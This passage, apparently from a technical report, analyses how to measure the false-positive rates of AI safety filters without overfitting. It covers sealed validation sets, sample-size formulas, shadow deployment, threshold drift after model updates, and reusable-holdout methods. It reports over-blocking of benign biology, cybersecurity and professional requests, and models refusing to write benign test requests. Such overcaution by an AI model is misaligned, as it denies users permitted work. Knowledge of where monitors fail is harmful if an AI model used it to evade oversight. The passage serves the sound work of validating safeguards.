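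When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it said the August update to the biology filter had reduced activations on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine by 85%. The 85% figure it had reported in August covers all the biology requests that the filter diverts, so the two figures measure different things. Both versions of the model still divert requests about professional research in the life sciences.

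With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also expected the cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the filters are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that users may now look for software vulnerabilities.

If 40 of every 100 interventions had been on requests to find vulnerabilities, allowing those requests would remove 40 interventions without making the filter any better at recognising harmless ones. Only the other 20 interventions removed would reflect greater accuracy. If the old approval set left out requests to find vulnerabilities because the filter was supposed to block them, it also can't show how reliably the new filter allows them.

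To find out whether overfitting contributed to the false positives on Fable 5, an outside reviewer would need several results for each version of a filter:

- the number of blocks on the benign set that Anthropic used to approve it, and how many earlier versions the company had tested on that set
- the number of blocks on a new sample from the same source, labelled by the same rules
- the number of blocks on a labelled sample of live requests, with clearly harmless requests counted separately from those in the safety margin

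If the launch version of the biology filter blocked about 90% of harmless biology questions in all three sets, deliberate caution would be enough to explain it. But if the August version blocked 2% of the harmless questions in its approval set and 10% in both the new sample and live traffic, that would be strong evidence of overfitting, provided that the samples were large enough and an early version of the filter blocked about the same share of harmless questions in each set.

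The two papers on Constitutional Classifiers and Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 do not compare a deployed filter's false-positive rate on its approval set with its rate on a fresh sample from the same source. Their results show that the measured rate can be many times higher on one set of benign requests than on another, but not how much reusing a set adds to the error.

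## What separate validation sets and fresh benign samples require

A developer can avoid adaptive overfitting by approving each filter on benign requests that had no influence on it. The developer has to keep these requests away from the people who build the filter, replace them after use, and collect enough of them to support the limit.

### Dividing the benign requests

The developer divides the available requests into three sets before any testing:

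- The development set is for finding and fixing mistakes. Developers may read its requests, write exceptions for them or add them to the training data.
- The validation set is for choosing among candidates and setting the threshold. Developers see each candidate's false-positive rate on it, but preferably not the text.
- The sealed set is for approval. Developers never see it, and a candidate reaches it only after they have finished choosing.

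If a candidate filter wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, a development set of 10,000 benign requests contains about 100 of its mistakes. That is usually enough to find the common causes, so developers don't need to read the sealed requests to learn what is wrong with the filter.

Developers can overfit to the validation set by testing many candidates on it, but this does limited damage. If a candidate that over-blocks scores well there by luck, it will probably fail on the sealed set, and the developer will lose only a round of work.

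Once a developer has read a sealed request, that request has to move to the development set, because the developer can now write an exception for it.

But moving only the blocked requests out of the sealed set makes the filter appear to block fewer benign requests than it does. If a filter blocks 100 of 10,000 sealed requests, and the developers read those 100 and move them out, the same filter would block none of the remaining 9,900. The developers should instead retire the whole set, or divide it into random batches beforehand and open one complete batch, including the requests the filter allowed.

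*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether AI systems give hazardous answers and divides its prompts in a similar way. Developers can practise on 12,000 prompts, a tenth of them public. MLCommons grades systems on another 12,000, which it keeps confidential. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to watch for overfitting.

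The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has the same problem with software that marks suspected abnormalities on medical scans. In its 2022 guidance, it discourages repeated tests on the same cases but accepts that new cases are hard to acquire. A company that reuses cases should draw each test set at random from a database that grows over time, use each case only a small, fixed number of times, and log every access. Its developers should receive only summary results. The company should also report results on new and previously used cases separately, because a better result on the used ones may mean that the developers tuned the software to them.

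The database has to grow because random draws from a fixed pool soon include requests that were already used. If a developer draws 10,000 requests from the same 100,000 for each approval, about 65% of the eleventh set will have appeared in an earlier set.

### How many requests the sealed set needs

Suppose a gate rejects any filter that blocks even one of n independent sealed benign requests. If e is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, a filter whose true rate is above e passes with a probability below (1 − e)^n, which is below exp(−en).

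Now suppose the developer tests k candidates, all fixed before the first test. The chance that at least one over-blocking filter passes is no more than the sum of the separate chances, or k × exp(−en). This holds even if the candidates are near-copies. To keep the total at or below d, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(k/d) / e

With e = 0.1% and d = 5%, testing one candidate takes about 3,000 requests, and testing 100 takes about 7,600, about two and a half times as many.

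The formula covers candidates that the developer revises after seeing earlier results only if each round gets a new set. To keep the total risk over 100 rounds at 5%, each round may contribute only 0.05%. Each set then needs about 7,600 requests, and all 100 need about 760,000. (If the gate returns only pass or fail, the developer can reuse one set at far lower cost.)

Using 3,000 new requests per round would more than halve the number needed, but the guarantee would apply only to each round separately. If 100 successive filters each had a 5% chance of wrongly passing, at least one would almost certainly do so.

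A developer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can divide the 5% risk unevenly. One method allows round t a risk of d / (t(t + 1)), where d is the full 5%, and these amounts never add up to more than d. The first round then needs about 3,700 requests and the hundredth about 12,200. Five rounds need about 26,000 requests in total, compared with 38,000 under the plan for 100 rounds, but running 100 rounds with the uneven split needs over a million.

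A gate that allows no blocks needs the fewest requests, but it also rejects many good filters. The table gives the number of requests at which a single filter with a true benign block rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, along with the chance that better filters pass.

| Blocks allowed | Requests needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.02% |
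|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

If a good filter fails by bad luck, the developer needs another round of testing and another set of requests. The smallest set may therefore not require the least testing and data overall.

### Drawing the sample from traffic

These calculations assume that the requests are a random sample of the benign traffic the filter will receive. The developer has to collect them before the current filter acts, because a log of completed conversations leaves out whatever that filter blocked, including many of the benign requests that a new filter is also likely to block.

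The sampling rule can considerably change the share of benign queries that a filter approves. Pal and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a filter on three sets of benign queries for one of Uber's agents. It approved 49% of the most frequent queries, 67% of a random sample and 53% of a broader collection. The larger model that Uber deployed approved 99% to 100% of each set.

The FDA accepts consecutive cases from each hospital as a representative sample. It also lets companies add difficult kinds of cases, such as small polyps, but not cases chosen based on how the software performed on them. By that standard, the data Ming and colleagues generate to retrain their filter would be unsuitable for approving it, because their system selects examples based on where the current version makes mistakes. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but the filter's error rate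 on those examples has no fixed relation to its error rate in traffic.

Privacy rules limit what the developer can keep. At Uber, routine monitoring records contain identifiers and totals instead of messages. Engineers keep message text only in samples, which they redact or cut down, protect with access controls and delete after a set period. The deletion deadline limits how long developers can reuse a sealed validation set. Redaction can bias the test, since a filter may treat "my daughter Anna" differently from a message with the name removed. The sample also excludes any users who refuse to have their messages stored.

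Random samples contain few requests from small groups. Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of benign traffic and the filter blocks 20% of the requests in it. A random sample of 10,000 benign requests would contain about ten in that language, and the filter would block about two of them. About one such sample in seven would contain no blocked requests in that language. A 0.1% limit on blocked benign requests would allow ten blocks across the whole sample, so even two would hardly affect whether the filter passed, although speakers of that language would find the product very hard to use.

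The developer can sample such groups separately. Suppose the developer wants to check that the false-positive rate is at most 1% in each of 20 groups, with a total risk of error of 5% and no blocks allowed. The formula then gives about 600 requests per group, or 12,000 in all. To estimate the overall rate from these samples, the developer weights each group's rate by its share of traffic.

Professions can matter as much as languages, but they are harder to sample because a request rarely states the user's job. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a filter that used the protected model's activations flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, although the team had set all of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The type of input can also matter. *PGuard* reports that its variants blocked an average of 0.11% to 0.60% of benign multimodal queries, a far smaller share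 than of benign text queries.

Ming and colleagues look for new kinds of harm by measuring how far each live conversation is from its ten nearest training examples. They group the most distant conversations, and people review each group of at least 30. A developer could use the same method to look for benign traffic missing from the approval set, though conversations in a language with very few users might never form a large enough group.

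### Labelling the sample

Live traffic has no labels, and some of it is harmful. If the developer treated all of it as benign, every correct block would count as a mistake.

At 30 seconds per request, labelling 760,000 requests would take about 6,300 hours, but measuring a false-positive rate doesn't require most of this work. A request that the filter allows can't be a false positive, and if only one request in 2,000 is harmful, the number of benign requests is almost the same as the total. So reviewers mainly need to label the requests the filter blocks. They should also get some allowed requests, mixed in at random and with the filter's verdicts hidden, so that they don't assume every request is harmful.

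Pal and colleagues reduce the work further by having a stronger language model judge each message without seeing the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

Small labelling errors have large effects at these rates. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones, and reviewers mislabel one in ten of the caught requests as benign. In a sealed set of 7,600 requests, a filter that never blocks a benign request would appear to make 0.34 mistakes on average. About 29% of the time, it would fail a gate that allows no mistakes. If reviewers instead label borderline benign requests as harmful, the measured false-positive rate will be too low.

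The FDA asks companies to define what counts as a correct answer and how they will combine reviewers' opinions before testing begins. For a filter, this means deciding beforehand which borderline requests it should allow. Otherwise, a developer who wants a candidate filter to pass can look at each blocked request and decide that it was harmful after all.

### Repeated requests from the same users

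If the filter blocks a user's first question, it will often block their later questions too, because they are about the same subject. Twenty requests from one nurse therefore provide less evidence than one request from each of 20 people.

Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ(m − 1)

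Dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the number of independent requests that would provide the same precision. Here m is the average number of requests per user, and ρ is the correlation between the filter's verdicts on two requests from the same user.

If 500 users send 10,000 requests, the average number per user, m, is 20. If the correlation between requests from the same user, ρ, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, and the sample gives about as much information as 2,100 independent requests. If the filter blocks none of the requests, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 0.14%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent requests.

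Collecting more requests from the same 500 users barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth at most 500 / 0.2 = 2,500 independent requests. If the developer instead took two requests from each of 5,000 users, those 10,000 requests would be worth about 8,300 independent ones.

The correlation is hard to know in advance and can't be estimated from a test with no blocks, but the developer can estimate it from an earlier filter's blocks. *GYROval* also cites a warning that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, with about 50 as the standard minimum. Limiting the sample to one request per user avoids most of the difficulty.

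The effect is large in existing benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages, the same adjustment made the standard error 1.88 times as large. A developer who translates a few hundred benign requests into ten languages likewise gets much less evidence than the total number of requests suggests.

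Related requests also have to stay in the same set, as paraphrases do in *PIDS-Bench*. Pal and colleagues keep linked conversations and near-duplicates together and limit how many examples come from one source.

### Benign requests written by language models

Language models can write thousands of labeled benign requests in an afternoon, with no privacy problem. But the sample-size formula then applies to the model's output, not to users' traffic. Testing 100,000 such requests would give a developer a very precise estimate of how often the filter blocks benign requests, but only for the kind this model writes.

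Pal and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,004 benign messages. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 836 of them, and the rest came from tasks that people had written for an earlier benchmark. The team's best filter blocked 3.6% of the benign messages, whereas the false-block rate in production was below 1% across various agents. The comparison is rough because the agents differed, but the benchmark clearly could not have replaced a measurement on production traffic.

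The same benchmark also has no message longer than 152 words. In production, 2.1% of prompts exceeded the filter's length limit, and the system rejected them before they reached the filter. Real users paste in whole documents, make typing errors and refer to things they said earlier, and a model won't reproduce these habits in the right proportions unless someone has measured them.

*BACGUARD* (2026) gives another example of missing cases. Its filter protects web applications from users who try to reach data they have no right to see. The filter blocked nothing in handwritten tests, a replayed session or traffic from an automated web browser, but the browser requested parts of the applications that the synthetic tests had left out. In a larger test, the filter blocked none of the 1,732 benign requests produced by a traffic generator. The paper's upper bound of 0.22% on the false-positive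 rate applies to the generator's traffic.

Models also refuse to write some benign requests. Ming and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 together, partly for variety and partly because a single model refused too often. The requests a cautious model refuses to write may well be the ones a cautious filter wrongly blocks, so leaving them out could make the filter look better than it is.

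The labels need checking too. Ming and colleagues ask for benign requests that are close to harmful ones, such as questions about gambling that seek to discourage it. They found that a general instruction to judge harmfulness didn't reliably separate the two, so they wrote a specific test for each subject.

Model-written requests are still useful in the development set because they can cover a product that has no traffic yet or provide many variations on a known mistake. For approval, they can supplement a sample of real requests if the developer reports the two results separately.

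### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the candidate runs on live traffic while the current filter continues to make the decisions. A developer can carry it out in six steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its threshold, and fix the length of the test and the passing rule.
2. Send the candidate a copy of every live request, or of a random share of them.
3. Record its verdicts without acting on them, so that users notice no difference.
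4. Have reviewers label the requests it would have blocked, mixed with some that it would have allowed.
5. Calculate the false-positive rate and its confidence interval, allowing for repeated requests from the same users.
6. If the candidate passes, let it block requests for a small share of traffic before extending it to everyone.

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a commercial version of the third step. In "detect mode", the filter reports what it found but takes no action. AWS suggests using this mode to try different filter strengths. A developer who does this is using the observed traffic as validation data, so they have to approve the chosen strength on later traffic.

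Anthropic uses shadow tests for its Constitutional Classifiers, and Pal and colleagues run one for every new policy. They compare the candidate policy's verdicts with the active filter's to find cases worth examining, but don't treat disagreements as errors. For example, the candidate is right if it allows a benign request that the active filter blocks. After the shadow test, they move the same frozen version to a limited rollout and restore the previous version if anything gets worse.

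Shadow tests can reveal mistakes that a small approval set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. The monitor had raised no false alarms in an offline test with only four benign cases. On its first shadow run, a rule against repetitive text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, then started the official test period and saw no alarms for 26 days. If the days were independent, this result is still compatible with a false alarm about one day in nine.

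Live traffic also provides new requests, so a developer can fix the filter's mistakes on one week's requests and test the revised filter on the next week's. Each extra round still adds to the total risk.

A shadow deployment can't show how users react to being blocked. Suppose 10,000 users each send one benign request, and the candidate filter would block 100 of them, or 1%. If the filter were live and each blocked user reworded the request twice and was blocked both times, it would block 300 of 10,200 requests, or 2.9%. The shadow test misses these retries because those users got an answer the first time.

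Blocked users may also leave the product. If 90 of the 100 blocked users do, the filter will later block only 10 of the remaining 9,910 requests. Its false-positive rate will fall to 0.1% even though the filter hasn't improved, and a new approval set drawn from this traffic will contain few requests like the ones it used to block.

In a limited rollout, the developer can measure these reactions by randomly assigning users to the old or new filter and comparing how often each group rewords requests, abandons conversations or stops using the product. Attackers also change their behaviour after a block, so a shadow test can't fully measure detection either.

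### When the protected model changes

Some filters read the internal activations of the model they protect. Updating that model changes the activations, and therefore the filter's scores, even if the filter is unchanged. An approval result from before the update may no longer apply.

Shire and Kim measured how updating a protected model changes the false-positive rates of simple filters of this kind. They set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the model without changing the filter. Across 18 cases, covering 16 updates to public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

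The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The filter's AUC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, barely changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911. A developer who monitored only the AUC would have missed the increase. After another Mistral update, the filter blocked far fewer benign prompts, but its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

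Most of the damage was in the first nine cases, which were mainly conversions of base models into instruction-following ones. Shire and Kim chose the other nine cases by a rule fixed in advance, and only three of the thresholds in that group failed. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

The developer can repair the filter by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases of the first group. New prompts from the same source worked about as well. But the repair doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

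The stored prompts must come from the population for which the developer set the original threshold, and nobody can have used them to fix the filter. If the developer had trained the filter to allow them, they would get unusually low scores, and a threshold that flagged 1% of them would flag more than 1% of other benign requests. The developer can use the validation set to choose the new threshold, then check the new flag rate on the sealed set.

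Harmful prompts in the stored set cause a more serious failure. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. If those scores come from harmful prompts, the threshold rises above the scores of nearly everything the filter should catch. Shire and Kim found that when high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, the repaired filter caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

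This can also happen without an attacker if the developer uses unlabelled traffic. Shire and Kim tested a method that adjusts the threshold to keep flagging the same share of traffic. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5% after the update, the detection rate fell to 20–32%. To guard against both failures, the developer can label the stored prompts, restrict who may change them, and repeat the gate's detection test after every threshold change.

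## Returning noisy or limited scores from a reused benign set

A developer who can't collect new benign requests for every round can keep the old approval set and restrict what the gate reports about it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a very similar case, in which a company repeatedly tests improvements to a system on one internal benchmark before deploying them, and the benchmark may eventually become unreliable. Hardt and his colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can access only through a program that limits the information in its answers.

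### Hiding single requests

Suppose a gate returns exactly how many of 1,000 benign requests a filter blocks. A developer guesses that a certain sentence is in the set, writes an exception for it and resubmits the filter. If the count falls from 20 to 19, the guess was right, and the developer has improved the score without necessarily improving how the filter handles any other request.

Suppose the gate adds random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of five requests. The difference between two noisy counts then has a standard deviation of about seven, so the developer can't detect a drop of one. The developer could still usually detect a repair that unblocks all 20 requests.

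Adding noise works better on large sets, because the number of requests' worth of noise needed to hide one request is about the same whatever the set's size. Noise of five requests is 0.005 percentage points on a set of 100,000, but 0.5 points on a set of 1,000, which is as large as the limit in the earlier examples.

Differential privacy makes this idea precise. A program is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in the data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, replacing one item can raise an answer's probability from 50% to at most about 55%. Researchers developed the definition to protect people whose records are in a database, but Dwork and colleagues showed that it also limits overfitting.

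This works even when the developer adapts to earlier answers, for two reasons. First, anything computed only from private answers is equally private, so the developer's next filter also depends very little on any single approval request. Second, if each of m answers is ε-differentially private, all of them together are mε-differentially private, even when each question depends on the previous answers. A filter that depends so little on each request can't have been fitted closely to the whole set.

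But if one user contributed 20 requests to the set, the noise has to hide all 20 together. Keeping only one request per user avoids this.

### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout, the best-known reusable holdout, saves privacy by saying nothing new when there is no problem to report. The developer has full access to a training set, and the program alone can read the holdout. Dwork and colleagues define it as follows:

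1. Choose a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B. Add noise to T to get a working tolerance.
2. For each model the developer submits, calculate its average score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the working tolerance plus some fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise, reduce the budget by one and draw a new working tolerance.
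5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

In step 3, the developer learns only that the training average is roughly right. This reveals so little about the holdout that the number of such answers can grow exponentially with the holdout's size. Step 4 reveals more, so the budget limits how often it can happen.

### The original experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout, with a tolerance of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, on the pure-noise data described earlier. No classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy on that data, but reusing an ordinary holdout of 10,000 data points gave a reported accuracy of over 63%. The accuracy Thresholdout reported was off by up to 4 percentage points, because it returned the training accuracy whenever that was within the tolerance of the holdout accuracy. The classifier's actual accuracy on the holdout showed essentially no overfitting.

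A program that hid everything would also prevent overfitting, so a second experiment included a real signal. In its data, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had values shifted slightly according to the label. A classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The simulated analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

### Thresholdout on a benign set

For a filter, the average score is the share of benign requests it blocks. The development set, which developers may read, replaces the training set, and the approval set replaces the holdout. A one-sided version suits filters best, because developers have little reason to worry if a filter blocks less of the approval set than of the development set. This version uses budget only when the filter blocks clearly more of the approval set.

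The settings from the experiment would be useless here. They made sense for accuracies between 50% and 63%. With a target of 0.1%, the tolerance of 4 percentage points is 40 times the target, and the noise is ten times the target. Suppose a filter blocks 0.1% of the development set and 3% of the approval set. The gap of 2.9 points is within the tolerance, so Thresholdout would return 0.1% (leaving aside the noise in the tolerance).

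Smaller settings need a much larger set. With the constants in the proof by Dwork and colleagues, a developer who wants to test 20 filters with a budget of five, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, needs about 57 billion benign requests. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and they used smaller values in their own experiment than the proof requires, but a developer who does the same loses the guarantee.

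Collecting a new set for each filter would require far fewer requests in total. If the true rates are near 0.1%, about 11,000 requests per filter, or 220,000 for all 20, would give the same accuracy.

The same problem affects the whole field. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the worst-case guarantees often do no better than dividing the data into a fresh piece for each test. Their tighter guarantees beat fresh pieces only when both the dataset and the number of rounds were large. The guarantees are weak partly because they have to cover a developer who is deliberately trying to overfit.

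### Less noise for rare events

Most of these guarantees also assume that the measured quantity varies as much as possible. The result for a single request is 1 if the filter blocks it and 0 if it doesn't, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of requests the filter blocks. This is 0.5 when the filter blocks half of all requests, but only about 0.032 when it blocks 0.1% of them. Noise scaled for the first case is about 16 times larger than necessary for the second.

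Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, therefore scale the noise to each query. Their program multiplies a random number by a fixed fraction of the standard deviation of the results on the reused set, then adds the product to the measured average. It also keeps the scale of the noise above a small minimum, because a filter that blocked nothing would have a standard deviation of zero and would otherwise get an exact answer.

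Their main theorem says how accurate the answers are. For k adaptively chosen queries on n items, let

τ = √( √(2k ln(2k)) / n )

Each query's error is divided by τ times the query's standard deviation or by τ², whichever is larger. The largest of these k ratios is at most 4 on average.

Suppose the developer tests 20 filters that each have a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, and wants the largest of the 20 errors to average no more than 0.1 percentage points. The theorem guarantees this with about 194,000 benign requests. The added noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.009 points, small enough not to obscure a 0.1% rate. Without the scaling, the noise would be set for a rate of 50% and have a standard deviation of about 0.15 points.

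The table compares this with drawing new requests for every round, at the same level of accuracy.

| Rounds | New requests for every round, in total | One reused set with scaled noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 90,000 | 194,000 |
| 100 | about 790,000 | 520,000 |
| 1,000 | about 13 million | 2.0 million |

For 20 rounds, the developer would do better to collect new requests. For 100 rounds, reusing a set takes fewer requests, and for 1,000 it takes less than a sixth as many. Scaled noise is therefore most useful to a team that runs an automated search with many rounds.

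A bound on the average error is a weak guarantee for an approval gate. Feldman and Steinke also derive a bound that holds with 90% probability, but it is ten times as large. Shrinking it to the size of the average-error bound takes 100 times as many requests, or about 19 million for the 20 filters. The actual errors would probably be much smaller than this bound.

*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) describes a simpler method whose guarantee weakens much less at high confidence. For each test, the gate draws requests at random from the approval set, runs the filter on them and reports the share blocked. It adds no other noise because the random draw already hides individual requests. If the gate holds 200,000 requests and draws 10,000 for each test, a filter with a true blocking rate of 0.1% blocks about ten, give or take three. Developers could easily understand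 and follow this rule. Blanc gives the required set size only up to an unspecified constant factor, so the table can't include this method.

### Checking the developer's own estimate

Rogers and colleagues proposed Guess and Check, another way to deal with pessimistic guarantees. The developer estimates a rate by any method and states a margin of error. The gate checks the estimate against a holdout and, if it is consistent, returns it unchanged. If it isn't, the gate returns a rounded holdout value and makes later checks stricter, because this answer reveals more about the holdout. In their simulations, the method answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case guarantee allowed. In one run of 40,000 queries, four checks failed.

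Those simulations allowed margins of several percentage points. A filter's developer might estimate from the development set that the filter blocks 0.1% of benign requests, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, so the claim to check is that the true rate is below 0.2%. By the method's formulas, about 35,000 approval requests are enough to confirm this in the twentieth round, with 95% confidence over the whole process. The filter must block no more than 35 of them, and every earlier check must have passed.

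A failed check requires many more requests than a successful one. The published method calculates the replacement answer with a formula that doesn't account for how rare the blocks are. At a margin of 0.1 points, it needs at least 2.3 million requests in the first round and 5.3 million in the twentieth. With only 35,000 requests, the first failure would end the process. A formula suited to rare events should reduce the number needed, as it does for successful checks.

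### The Ladder

The methods so far return a figure for every candidate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method that returns a new figure only when a model improves enough. It is designed for machine-learning competitions, where the public ranking only has to show each team's best result so far. The method compares each submitted model's error rate with the team's previous best. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the method publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, so the team can't tell whether the new model was slightly better or much worse.

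With k submissions and n test items, the error in the Ladder's published best score is at most of the order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). This bound grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than the √(k / n) error that is possible when a leaderboard publishes every score, but halving it takes about eight times as many test items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order (log k / n)^(1/2).

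Tracking the best score is easier because it can improve only a limited number of times. If the step is 0.1 percentage points and the first filter blocks 2% of the approval set, the published figure can fall at most 20 times, whether the developer submits 20 filters or 2,000. In every other round, the developer sees the old figure again. This limits how many different filters the developer could submit, by the counting argument described earlier.

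For 20 rounds, with figures between 0% and 2% rounded up to the next 0.1 percentage point, there are at most about 131 billion such filters. The chance that a filter with a true rate of 0.2% has a measured rate of 0.1% or less shrinks exponentially as the set grows. With about 93,000 requests, the chance that any filter the developer submits has a true rate of at least 0.2% and a measured rate of at most 0.1% is under 5%. By the same method, using new requests for every round would take about 390,000 in total.

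The general formula in Blum and Hardt's proof would require billions of requests at this step size. The number is so large because the formula allows for any error rate from 0 to 100%, and therefore up to 1,000 improvements, and because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events.

Blum and Hardt used 4,000 hidden labels to test a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Their simulated attacker submitted random answers, kept the ones that scored well and combined them by majority vote. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a score far better than chance, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from luck. They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. It changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant.

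Blum and Hardt's parameter-free Ladder publishes a new score if the improvement is larger than its estimated standard error. Suppose a developer adds exceptions that free d approval requests and cause no new blocks. The estimated standard error is then about √d requests, so freeing two is enough for a new score. Blum and Hardt warn that the normal approximation behind their test fails when error rates are very close to zero, as they are here. A fixed step, chosen in advance, is safer for a benign set.

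Splitting the work among several teams can also weaken the protection if each team gets its own Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Developers who share results should therefore use the same Ladder.

### A limit on false positives is a different task

The Ladder tracks one number, but approving a filter depends on both its false-positive rate and how many harmful requests it catches. Suppose the limit on false positives is 0.5% and the best filter so far blocks 0.2% of the approval set. The developer would prefer a new filter that blocks 0.4% but catches many more harmful requests. A Ladder on the false-positive rate would repeat 0.2% both for this filter and for one that blocked 0.9%, so the developer couldn't tell which of the two was within the limit.

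The gate could instead track the best detection rate among the filters that meet the limit, and publish only improvements of at least one percentage point. If the first approved filter catches 90% of harmful requests, the gate can publish at most ten more improvements. This also keeps the history short, while giving the developer the figure they most need.

However, Blum and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover this score, because it applies to an average over test items, which changes by at most 1/n when one item changes. Here, one more blocked request can move a filter's false positive rate from 0.5% to just over the limit and change its score from a 95% detection rate to a rejection. The developer also knows the detection rate from separate tests on harmful requests, so if an obvious improvement isn't published, the developer can tell that the filter failed on the benign set. In effect, the gate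 returns a pass-or-fail result on false positives, and the guarantee has to come from counting those results.

Reporting separate rates for different subjects or languages would also weaken the Ladder by giving a filter many more ways to set a new record, as on leaderboards with several criteria.

### How many answers any method can give

Better mathematics may reduce the constants, but *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) established a limit on how many arbitrary questions one set can support. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen queries on n items if the person asking knows the true population and chooses the worst possible questions.

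For 1,000 benign requests, n² is a million, so a team that tests 20 or even 2,000 filters is far below this limit. Long before reaching it, the team would have trouble measuring a 0.1% rate accurately on 1,000 requests. The result is more useful for estimating how the benign set must grow with the number of rounds. As *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) summarises it, an efficient method needs a set that grows at least with the square root of the number of queries. A general method that supports 100 times as many rounds will therefore need about ten times as many requests.

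Dwork and colleagues describe a program that can answer almost exponentially many queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data items. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible requests of just 50 tokens.

Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid the limit by revealing less about the benign set. Thresholdout gives new information only when a model has overfitted its training set, and the Ladder does so only when a model clearly beats the previous best score. Neither method helps with distribution mismatch.

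### The budget and the missing error messages

Thresholdout's budget could run out quickly during filter development. If developers write an exception for every blocked request in the development set, the filter's block rate there falls to zero, but its block rate on the approval set may stay well above zero. Every round with such a gap would spend budget. Developers can avoid this by taking the initial estimate from a separate validation set whose requests nobody reads. Dwork and colleagues confirm that the guarantee holds for an initial estimate from any source.

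When the budget runs out, the developer needs a new approval set. Reusing the old one without the program would bring back the overfitting problem, because the earlier answers have already influenced the filter.

The developer also loses the list of wrongly blocked approval requests, because noise can't make such a list safe to release. A program can print a request's text only if the request is in the set, so replacing that request changes the probability of that output from a substantial value to zero. This violates differential privacy for any value of ε. Looser versions of the definition allow rare exceptions, but a program that regularly prints blocked requests would violate those too.

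Developers therefore have to find mistakes elsewhere, which gets harder as the filter improves. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of benign requests makes only about ten mistakes on a development set of 10,000. Finding 100 mistakes would take about 100,000 requests, though developers can reuse these freely because approval doesn't depend on them.

Separate rates for each group of users would partly replace the list, since they show which groups to look at. But each group rate counts as another answer. If the gate reports an overall rate and 20 group rates in each of 20 rounds, it gives 420 answers instead of 20. Feldman and Steinke's guarantee would then require about 1.2 million benign requests, instead of 194,000, to keep the overall rate as accurate as before.

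## Returning only pass or fail from a reused benign set

A gate can limit its feedback further by telling the developer only whether a filter passed or failed, without giving the block rate or any of the blocked requests. The gate adds no noise, and a simple counting argument gives the number of requests the benign set needs.

### Counting the possible histories

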